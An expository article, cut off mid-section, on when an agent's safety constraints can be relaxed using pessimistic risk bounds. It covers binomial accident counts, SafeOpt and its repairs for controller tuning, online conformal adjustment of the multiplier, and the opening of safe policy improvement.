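# Relaxing an Agent's Safety Constraints Only When the Upper Bound on Risk Is Tolerable

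## The rule: relax a constraint only when the highest plausible risk is tolerable

A safety constraint limits what an agent may do. An agent is any system that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot or a language model that operates software tools. The constraint may forbid an action, cap some measured danger, or require the agent to keep following an older and better understood way of acting. Designers usually set these limits before anyone knows how dangerous the forbidden behaviour is, so they set them strictly. Some limits then turn out to prevent very little harm while blocking a lot of useful work, and somebody has to decide when to loosen them.

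One approach, which researchers in several fields have reached in different ways, is to keep the constraint by default. The agent relaxes it only when a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk, not just the average estimate, is below a level the designer fixed in advance.

### Reward, cost and the cap

Reinforcement learning is the most common mathematical setting for the rule. In it, an agent learns by trial which actions earn a high reward, a number that records success. The agent learns a policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why subtracting points for damage rarely guarantees that the agent will avoid it. An agent that loses 100 points per collision may still collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if the designer set the penalty at the wrong scale.

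A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action.) Alongside the reward the agent receives a cost, a number that records harm or danger, and the designer sets a tolerance d. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

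No amount of reward can now justify a cost above d. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) give an example with two actions, where the action with the higher reward has an average cost above the tolerance. The best policy chooses that action with probability 3/4 and the lower-cost action otherwise.

The cap in this standard form applies to the expected cost, so it does not distinguish a policy that costs 1 on every run from one that costs 100 on one run in a hundred. Some formulations therefore replace the expected cost with a measure of the tail, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst few per cent of outcomes. A designer worried about rare catastrophes has to account for them when defining cost, because no later step in the procedure does so.

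### The test

Nobody knows J_c(π) exactly. The agent has an estimate μ of what acting without the constraint would cost, and a measure σ of how uncertain that estimate is. The designer picks a multiplier β, and the rule reads:

relax the constraint if μ + βσ ≤ d; otherwise retain it.

The left-hand side is an upper confidence bound. If the method's assumptions hold, the true cost exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. A smaller δ requires a larger β. The tolerance d is how much danger the designer accepts, and δ is how often the designer accepts being wrong about that danger. They are easy to confuse because both are often 5%. When the test succeeds, the ban or the duty to follow the old policy is relaxed, while d and δ stay the same.

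Zheng and Ratliff built an algorithm on this test. For every action in every situation, it averages the costs seen so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For an untried action the margin alone exceeds 1, so the algorithm treats the action as maximally costly until observations lower the estimate. They call this "pessimism in the face of cost uncertainty". The agent starts from a baseline policy, which is an existing way of acting that the designer trusts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs respects the cap at every time step. This guarantee is stronger than a single test can give, and SafeOpt, the next case, also depends on a guarantee of this kind.

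In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents that relied on the plain estimate μ were less safe than agents that accounted for uncertainty. The paper's method learns a model of how a machine moves, draws many versions of that model that fit what the agent knows, and requires the cost to stay under the cap in every version. It was compared with a variant that checked only the average model. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the variant broke the safety limit while the full method kept to it throughout. On a remote-controlled race car, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, relying on the mean estimate also led to higher costs during training. The car results come from three runs, too few to establish the size of the effect, but they agree with the simulations.

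### One accident in fifty, twenty in a thousand

Accident counts show the same thing with simpler mathematics. Suppose one robot has tried a forbidden manoeuvre under supervision 50 times and had one accident, and a second robot has tried a different manoeuvre 1,000 times and had 20. The estimated accident rate is 2% for both, and the designer tolerates 5%.

The exact bound for such counts, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, comes from asking how high the true accident rate p could be before a record this good became implausible. For k accidents in n independent trials it is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer accidents has dropped to δ:

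Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j trials out of n. With one accident in 50 and δ = 5%, the solution is p = 9.1%. At that rate a series of 50 trials has no accident with probability 0.8% and exactly one with probability 4.2%, which makes 5% together. For 20 in 1,000 the solution is 2.9%. The designer keeps the first constraint and relaxes the second, although the two estimates are equal.

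| Record | Estimate | Rough bound (μ + 1.645σ) | Exact 95% bound | Decision at d = 5%, by the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 50 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 9.1% | retain |
| 20 accidents in 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% | relax |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0% | 25.9% | retain |
| 0 in 50 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% | retain |
| 0 in 59 | 0% | 0% | 4.95% | relax |
| 0 in 299 | 0% | 0% | 0.997% | relax |

The rough column uses the bell-curve approximation, with σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/n). This causes little error with a thousand trials, but it fails when there are no accidents, because σ is then zero and a single clean trial would lift any ban. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject the approximation for this reason in *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. Near 0 and 1, the approximation's intervals contain the true rate far less often than they should.

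A designer can also be too cautious. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for any cost with a known range, and for a single test at 95% it adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the estimate. For the robot with 20 accidents in 1,000 trials, the bound is 5.9%, so a designer who used it would keep a constraint that the exact bound would allow them to relax. The bound is valid, but it is high because it ignores how rare the accidents are. GS and colleagues apply the inequality to rewards, which have a wide range, and for one policy with a mean reward of about 26 they get a guaranteed minimum of about −274.

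With no accidents at all the equation for p shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and at 95% confidence the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten trials without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Drug regulators rely on a shortcut called the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) use the exact formula to work out how many patients a study needs. Up to 31% of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose hearing irreversibly. If seven patients take a protective drug alongside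 it and none loses any hearing, the researchers can put the rate below 31% with 90% confidence. Carter and Woolson warn against treating a clean result in so few patients as a sign that a treatment is harmless.

GS and colleagues apply this test to trained policies, with a tolerance of 5% and 10,000 simulated runs each. One policy, which drove a simulated car and was trained under a cost limit, failed in 4.60% of runs. The upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, so it did not pass. It would have passed with a bound of about 4.9% if they had tested only that noise setting, but they tested nine at once, which required a wider margin. They also counted runs in which the car did not complete its task as failures. For safety violations alone, the bound was 3.4%, which is within the tolerance.

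### What a clean record leaves open

The binomial calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they share one accident rate, and that the tester fixes their number beforehand. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-event formula to software that flags machine-written text, points out that shared authorship among the test documents can break independence and that stopping in response to results breaks the fixed-number condition. GS and colleagues come close to the second mistake when they suggest extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. By their figures, a tester who wants 90% confidence that the failure rate is under 5% needs 45 runs without a failure, or 77 runs with one. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of passing the 45-run test, which is within the 10%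 that this confidence level allows. If the tester may continue to 77 runs after a single failure, the chance of passing at either point rises to 14.5%. Extending a test is legitimate, but it requires a bound designed for checking the results repeatedly.

A low bound on the risk per trial can also allow a high risk over a long deployment. If the true accident rate is 0.9%, which 299 clean trials cannot exclude at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one accident in the next hundred trials is about 60%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents that might complete a dangerous task in several stages. Suppose that testers start an agent ten times at each of four stages and it fails every time. They want 97.5% confidence that its probability of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The test results support that claim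 for up to 169 attempts, by the paper's analytic bound, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the paper stresses that the test itself cannot check this assumption.

### Two readings of "95%"

The bounds so far are frequentist, which means that the true accident rate is treated as a fixed unknown number and the data as random. If many testers repeated the whole series of trials, at least 95% of them would compute a bound above the true rate. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 9.1%. That claim requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates before the trials. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, and the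 95% credible bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, ten clean trials give a credible bound of 23.8%, close to the frequentist 25.9%. If the designer instead starts with a prior as favourable as 98 earlier clean trials would have produced, the same ten trials give a bound of 2.7%, and the agent relaxes the constraint. That low bound comes almost entirely from the prior. Using such a prior is sensible if it summarises real experience with similar machines, but if the designer guessed it, the agent has relaxed a constraint mostly on the basis of that guess.

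On either reading, σ has to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) distinguish this from randomness in the world itself. More observations shrink the error bar on an estimated rate, but each single event stays as unpredictable as before. For a robot with a 2% accident rate, the standard deviation of a single trial is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, however many trials are observed. A designer who used that number as σ, with β = 1.645, would always get a bound of 25%, so the constraint would never change.

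More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every observation comes from one region, but the question is about another, where the answer depends on a hidden coin flip. A million more observations from the first region would not reveal the answer, but one from the second would. Constrained agents are prone to this problem because the constraint keeps them out of the region where the informative data are. Somebody has to arrange supervised trials, find a trustworthy simulator, or move the boundary in steps small enough that data from one side are informative about the other.

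### Two errors of unequal weight

The test limits how often an agent relaxes a constraint it should have kept, but not how often it keeps one it could have relaxed. Suppose the designer runs 100 trials, tolerates a 5% accident rate and wants 95% confidence. The agent then relaxes the constraint only if the trials produce at most one accident. A manoeuvre with a true accident rate just over 5% passes the test less than 4% of the time, but one with a true rate of 2%, well within the tolerance, fails 60% of the time.

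A serious objection to this lopsidedness is that, if each accident does a fixed amount of harm and each success a fixed amount of good, the expected balance of the next trial depends only on the mean of the posterior. An agent that maximises expected value should then look at μ and ignore βσ. But this calculation leaves out three considerations. Some accidents end the experiment, so an agent that can learn more before risking one has reason to wait. The posterior may also be wrong, in which case its mean is wrong too. And the designer may have promised other people that the risk stays under d, which a good average across many decisions does not guarantee. Where accidents are minor and reversible, these considerations are much weaker, and so is the case for a large β. Carter and Woolson argue similarly that a pilot study in medicine can use a lenient error rate because a mistaken pass leads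 only to another trial, while the same mistake in a late-stage trial could expose many patients to a drug that does not work.

Caution reduces the reward an agent earns. In Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, the total loss, compared with the best policy that respects the cap, grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T time steps. Running ten thousand times longer therefore multiplies the total loss by about a thousand, and the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Testing takes the most runs when a policy's failure rate is close to the tolerance. GS and colleagues calculate that, at 90% confidence and a tolerance of 5%, a policy with ten failures needs 306 runs to pass, while a policy with a hundred failures needs 2,275, by which point its observed failure rate is 4.4%.

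### Calibration

All of this assumes that the method is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that 95% bounds hold 95% of the time. To check, a designer could take 200 of the method's past bounds and compare each with the accident rate later measured over a long period. About 190 should lie above the true rate. If only 160 do, the supposed 95% bounds hold only about 80% of the time, and the real δ is about 20%. The designer can correct this by using a larger β or a better model.

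Passing this check does not prove that the relaxed constraints are safe, because the rule selects cases with low bounds, and bounds that are too low are more likely to be selected. Suppose that 190 of 200 bounds hold, 40 fall under the tolerance, and 8 of the 10 that fail are among those 40. The method is calibrated overall, yet one in five of the bounds the designer acted on was wrong. Work on safe learning therefore often uses a stricter definition of "calibrated". Vignola and colleagues call a model well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth lies within βσ of the estimate for every situation, action and episode simultaneously.

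### Five questions for every case

The cases below differ in their mathematics and in what is at stake, so we compare them by asking the same five questions about each, starting with the accident count.

1. What is the constraint? Here it is a ban on one manoeuvre.
2. Where does the bound come from? Here, from the binomial formula and a tally of supervised trials.
3. What does the agent do when the bound does not clear the tolerance? It leaves the manoeuvre alone, which is harmless for a robot that can stand still and no answer at all for an aircraft in flight.
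4. What can bring the constraint back? In the formula, nothing can. Unless someone keeps counting after the ban has gone and recomputes the bound, a robot whose brakes wear out will go on using a permission that it earned when they were new.
5. Which assumption carries the guarantee? For the accident count it is that the trials are independent and that the accident rate in use is the rate in the test.

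## SafeOpt: widening a robot's permitted settings, and what happens when the bounds are guessed

A safety constraint blocks the trials that could justify lifting it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, can get around this problem when the forbidden settings are close to permitted ones. It predicts the danger of an untried setting from trials of nearby settings, and permits the setting once even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable.

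Engineers mostly use SafeOpt to tune controllers, the programs that turn a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. A controller has a few settings that somebody has to choose, such as how hard a drone should correct when it drifts off course. The drone lags behind if the correction is too weak, and oscillates and may crash if it is too strong. Bayesian optimisation automates the search for good settings by building a statistical model of the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adding a constraint. In constrained Bayesian optimisation only the final settings have to respect the limit, so the drone may break it during the search, whereas in safe Bayesian optimisation, which includes SafeOpt, every trial has to respect it.

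Each setting a has a performance f(a) and a safety margin g(a), such as how far the drone stays below a speed limit during a test flight. A setting is safe if g(a) ≥ 0. Nobody knows either function in advance, and each flight gives only a noisy measurement of both. The constraint forbids every setting outside a permitted set, which at first contains one or a few settings that an engineer already knows to be safe.

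### Learning about a setting without trying it

SafeOpt makes its predictions with Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, so it describes which curves are plausible before anyone has taken a measurement. At any one setting, the plausible values form a bell curve. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. The correlation is near 1 for close settings, so a measurement at one greatly narrows the plausible values at the other, and it falls to near 0 for distant settings. The engineer chooses the length scale, which determines how quickly the correlation falls. A longer length scale describes a function that changes more gradually.

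Each trial updates this prior to a posterior, which has an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ at every setting, tried or untried. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the standard formulas for a prior mean of zero:

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a)

Here y is the list of measurements, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. K is the table of covariances between the settings already tried, and k(a) lists the covariances between those settings and a. The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements. The uncertainty σ starts at its prior value and falls as trials accumulate nearby. The second formula does not include y, so σ depends on where the trials took place, not on their results. A surprisingly bad flight lowers the estimate around it but does not widen the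 error bars.

Suppose a controller has one number to set. The prior standard deviation is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two settings. With β = 2, the lower bound before any trial is −2 everywhere, so the only permitted setting is 0, which the engineer knows to be safe. A flight at 0 gives a safety margin of 1, and a second flight, at 0.4, also gives 1.

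| Setting | μ and σ after the first flight | Lower bound μ − 2σ | μ and σ after the second flight | Lower bound μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 and 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.99 and 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 and 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.85 and 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 and 0.80 | −0.99 | 0.75 and 0.40 | −0.06 |

After the first flight, 0.4 is permitted but 0.8 is not. The flight at 0.4 then provides enough evidence to permit 0.8 before anyone has tried it. The permitted region grows in steps, each based on evidence from settings that were already permitted.

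Evidence from one setting applies to another only because the kernel assumes that the safety margin changes gradually. If the engineer had chosen a length scale four times as long, the first flight alone would have given the setting at 0.8 a lower bound of 0.53, and the algorithm would have permitted it immediately. Measurements at 0 could not have shown that this length scale was too long.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

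SafeOpt's test is the rule μ + βσ ≤ d, written for safety instead of cost. If the cost is the negative of the safety margin, c(a) = −g(a), then the estimated cost is −μ, σ stays the same and the tolerance is 0. The rule becomes −μ + βσ ≤ 0, which is equivalent to requiring that the lower bound on safety, μ − βσ, be at least 0. If μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 at some setting, then with β = 2 the lower bound is 0.1 and SafeOpt permits the setting. With the same data but β = 3, the bound is −0.1 and SafeOpt rejects it.

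One round of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. It computes the interval μ ± βσ for safety and for performance at every setting on a grid.
2. It forms the safe set, which contains the starting settings and every setting whose lower bound on safety is at least 0.
3. Within the safe set, it marks the settings that could still turn out to be the best, meaning those whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound.
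4. It also marks the settings that could enlarge the safe set. These are usually near the edge, and a good result there would lift some forbidden neighbour over the threshold.
5. From all the marked settings it tries the one with the widest interval, adds the measurements to the data and starts again.

When the trials end, the algorithm returns the setting with the highest lower bound on performance. The optimism in steps 3 and 4 affects only which permitted setting is tried next. It cannot lead to a forbidden setting being tried, because step 2 uses the pessimistic end of the interval to determine which settings are permitted.

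In the original version of step 2, the engineer also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how steeply the safety margin can change. If the lower bound at a permitted setting is 0.6 and L = 2, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.3, so every setting within that distance is also safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop L in their practical version and rely on the Gaussian process alone, because a wrong L can block useful settings or admit unsafe ones.

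If no new setting clears the threshold, SafeOpt keeps flying the drone with the settings it already has, so it needs at least one safe setting to begin with. Recent variants also need one, including the algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026). SafeOpt also cannot find a second region of safe and better settings if it lies beyond a dangerous one, so Berkenkamp and colleagues compare their algorithm with the best setting that any cautious search could reach from the same start. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and gets within a chosen accuracy of that reachable optimum after a finite number of trials.

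The full proof requires each new interval to lie inside the previous one, so that an admitted setting stays admitted. The practical version recomputes the intervals from all the data and can withdraw a permission when later flights contradict it. Neither version accounts for changes in the machine due to wear.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone whose proprietary onboard controller they could not model. Overhead cameras measured its position. In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned two numbers that set how strongly the drone corrects its position and how strongly it damps its speed. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre. The constraint ruled out settings that performed significantly worse than the initial one, which was stable but slow. The researchers deliberately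 included settings in the search range that would certainly have crashed the drone.

None of the algorithm's 30 flights broke the limit. The first few used settings close to the initial one, the next ones used a wider range to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones used settings clustered around the best one found. The tuned controller completed the movement quickly and smoothly.

In the second experiment, the researchers switched to a more sophisticated controller and measured performance by how closely the drone tracked its target position. They again defined safety as a minimum level of performance. The algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which track a sudden change of target well but also amplify measurement noise, and the researchers stopped after the first serious crash. They then added a separate constraint that limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per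 second. With this limit, the algorithm stopped enlarging the safe set before it violated a constraint, and it still found a better controller. The original bound failed to prevent the crash because it applied to the wrong quantity, which no choice of β could have corrected.

A third experiment used data from one task in another. The drone first flew a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second, with limits on its tracking error and rotation. The researchers then added flying speed to the model as an input, so that results at low speed also counted, with less weight, at slightly higher speeds. Starting from the data for the slow circle, the algorithm raised the speed step by step to 1.8 metres per second within the limits. Going faster would have broken the limit on tracking error. The theory for this version assumes that at least one safe setting is known at every speed. If none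 is known, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm stop and request help from an expert.

Thirty flights without an accident are weak evidence on their own. Even if the flights had been independent trials with the same risk, the zero-accident formula would allow a failure rate of up to 9.5% per flight at 95% confidence. The case for SafeOpt's safety therefore depends on its bound, and in these experiments the researchers set the multiplier to 2 instead of using the bound from their theorem.

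### How large β has to be

If the Gaussian process describes the function correctly, the true safety margin at a single setting chosen in advance has a 2.3% chance of falling below μ − 2σ. This guarantee is too weak for SafeOpt, which checks every setting on the grid and moves to those that pass, so an error at any of them can admit an unsafe setting. SafeOpt also repeats the check after every trial, using data from settings it chose based on earlier results. It therefore needs a bound designed for repeated checking, as an extended accident test does.

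As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, a constant multiplier β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole series. In the worst case, where 30 trials all lie exactly at the edge of what the bound permits and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 50%. The actual chance should be lower, because real trials are often well inside the edge and their errors are correlated, but a constant β does not guarantee any particular limit for the series.

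What SafeOpt needs is a sequence of multipliers β_t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β_tσ of the estimate at all settings and after every number of trials t. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula that most proofs about SafeOpt use:

β_t = B + R √( 2 (γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The permitted failure probability δ enters through a logarithm, so a stricter δ raises β_t only slightly. R measures the size of the noise. Large errors must occur no more often than they would under a bell curve with standard deviation R. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for more general kinds of noise. The term γ_{t−1} is the most information that any t − 1 measurements could provide about the function. For the common kernels, it grows more slowly than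 the number of trials, so β_t rises gradually.

B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions associated with the kernel. The norm is large if the function takes extreme values or varies faster than the kernel would suggest. Where nobody has taken a measurement, a function with norm B can lie up to B prior standard deviations from zero. Far from the data, a multiplier of 2 therefore covers only functions that stay within two prior standard deviations of zero.

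The formula includes B because the guarantee is frequentist, whereas the σ of a Gaussian process describes functions drawn at random from the prior. An actual drone's function may be unusual under that prior, and B limits how unusual. If B is 10, β_t is above 10 regardless of the data, so a setting with μ = 0.5 passes only if σ is below 0.05. With β = 2, the same setting passes once σ falls to 0.25.

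Most practical applications are less cautious and use a constant, usually 2 or 3, according to Stenger and colleagues. They think such a constant may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, though it often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid bound.

### Ten thousand runs with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the shortcut fails, using artificial functions so that they could compare the band with the true function. They generated 100 functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band μ ± 2σ. On average, the function left the band at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The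 standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the band must have failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. The test was demanding because the measurements came from a quarter of the range and the check covered all of it.

A function can leave the band without causing harm if SafeOpt never tries the settings where this happens. The researchers therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with β = 2 and a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

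In the summary of the experiments, 28.62% is the result for the worst of 100 functions and the average is 3.95%, so the higher figure is not a general failure rate for SafeOpt. The functions also aren't a sample of real machines, because the researchers built them to have a norm of 10, for which a multiplier of 2 is far too small. The worst case still matters because setting β = 2 gives up a guarantee that covers every function within the norm limit, and someone with a new machine cannot tell in advance whether its function is one of the bad ones.

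Fiedler and colleagues argue that adjusting β after 2 turns out to be too low defeats the purpose of SafeOpt. The method is meant for machines on which no violation is acceptable, and the only way to discover that β is too low is to cause one. This argument is convincing for a reactor or a patient, but weaker for a cheap robot that can fall over without damage. For such cases, they recommend methods that accept a few crashes in return for faster learning.

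### Two repairs, and what each still assumes

The first repair uses a valid multiplier, and Fiedler and colleagues call the result Real-β-SafeOpt. It keeps the algorithm but replaces γ with a quantity computed from the settings actually tried, which avoids some of the excess caution in the formula above. With δ = 1% and the correct norm of 10, it caused no violations in 10,000 runs on the function where β = 2 had failed.

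They also tested what happens when the engineer gets the norm wrong. The table gives the results over 100 functions, along with those for LoSBO, their second repair. Final performance is the share of the gap between the safety threshold and the function's true maximum that the algorithm had closed after 20 trials.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
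|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the guaranteed limit of 1%, but that limit applies to each function separately, and for one function the rate was over 13%. Choosing a large B is safe but often keeps the search from starting. This happened in two thirds of the runs with twice the correct value, and in almost a third even with the correct value.

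So an engineer needs a fairly accurate value for B, the limit on the norm. But Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that this limit cannot currently be derived from the kind of knowledge engineers usually have. Newer algorithms still require it. For example, the one in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), for machines that tune themselves jointly, takes a known B as an input.

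Real-β-SafeOpt also depends on the kernel. In another test, the researchers used a length scale four times too long, the same mistake that opened the setting at 0.8 too early in the example above. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is far above 1%. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations on real hardware caused by badly chosen Gaussian process parameters. Many later studies fixed these parameters in advance, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done. This prevents the data from distorting the fit, but researchers still need a way to find the right values.

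The second repair, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation or LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety test altogether. It needs two numbers: the cap L on how steeply the function can change, and a limit E on how far a measurement can be from the truth. If a trial at setting a gives a measured safety margin y, LoSBO admits every setting a′ for which

y − E − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0.

The true margin at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance between a and a′. With y = 0.9, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every setting within 0.4 of the trial is safe. If L and E are correct, this conclusion is certain and involves no δ. The Gaussian process still decides which permitted setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a low β can make the search inefficient but not unsafe. The engineer can therefore adjust β freely, even during the search.

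LoSBO was the best method on every measure in the tests, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers calculated L from the functions themselves and added 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown machine. They also set E to twice the true noise limit, to avoid false alarms. In practice L has to come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. It can't be estimated from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. Real measurement noise may also have no strict limit. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually find the reachable optimum, though Fiedler and colleagues saw no run of experiments in which it failed to explore properly.

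The two research groups appear to disagree about which assumption is easier to make because they compare the Lipschitz constant, L, with different quantities. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare it with the kernel's length scale, and drop L because they find a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues compare it with B, and keep L because an engineer can understand a limit on a slope. A length scale may well be easier to choose than a slope limit, but the bound also needs B to be valid, and Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided choosing B in the quadrotor experiments by setting the multiplier to 2. For a machine that must not fail, the slope limit is the better basis, since an engineer can at least check it against physics.

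### Adjusting β after each violation

A third approach allows some violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) lets the designer choose a tolerated share α of unsafe trials, and its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts β during the search to stay within it. Online conformal prediction methods widen or narrow error bars according to how often earlier bars have failed.

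SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score. Each unsafe trial raises the score by a large amount, each safe trial lowers it by a smaller one, and β increases with the score. When the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may use only the starting settings until the score falls below 1. For example, in a search of 50 trials with α = 30%, the paper's step size and a starting score of 0, an unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.45, so the second trial has to use a starting setting. If the trials from then on are safe, β is 1.6 for the third trial, 0.45 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth. At β = 0, the algorithm relies on its estimate with no allowance for uncertainty until the next unsafe trial.

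This method therefore restores a constraint after harm has occurred, and between violations it can be much less cautious than SafeOpt. But its guarantee holds for any safety function and any kernel, even a badly chosen one. The guarantee requires only that the starting settings are actually safe and that feedback reveals each violation. When that feedback is noisy, the designer also needs a limit on how often large errors occur, and the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured margin exceeds zero by a set amount. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ.

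Zhang and colleagues compared SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP on an artificial problem with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, averaging the results over 1,000 experiments. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations, but its share of unsafe trials exceeded 30% for a considerable part of the search. SAFE-BOCP, with its tolerance set to 30%, stayed below that level throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible value after 20 trials, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%. When the kernel was correct and B was sufficient, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials, while SAFE-BOCP, with a tolerance of 10%, reached 84.5%. An engineer who trusts the model would therefore give up very little by choosing SafeOpt.

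Two further tests used data closer to real applications. In one, the algorithms recommended films to ten users from a public set of ratings, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt missed its target of zero unsafe recommendations because the researchers could not calculate the norm of the function describing a user's taste and had to guess B = 3. SAFE-BOCP stayed within every tolerance they set. In the other test, a simulated chemical reactor, SafeOpt met its target only when the measurements were very noisy, because more noise means a larger β, which happened to compensate for the poor model.

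Which guarantee is useful depends on how much harm a single violation does. A 10% tolerance allows two unsafe trials in 20. For the film recommender, that means two films the user dislikes, but for the quadrotor it could mean two crashes.

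## Safe policy improvement: keeping the old policy where data are scarce

SafeOpt collects data by running trials one at a time. A hospital can't improve its treatment policy this way, because a bad trial harms a patient, but it may have records of thousands of past treatments. In offline reinforcement learning, the aim is to learn a policy from a fixed dataset like this, without new trials. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives two more examples: crop management, where the result of a decision may take years to appear, and software that runs on many devices at once and is hard to patch. In both, a bad update could do damage for a long time before anyone corrected it.

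The records usually come from an existing policy, such as the habits of the hospital's doctors. This is the baseline, π_b. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy π for which

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

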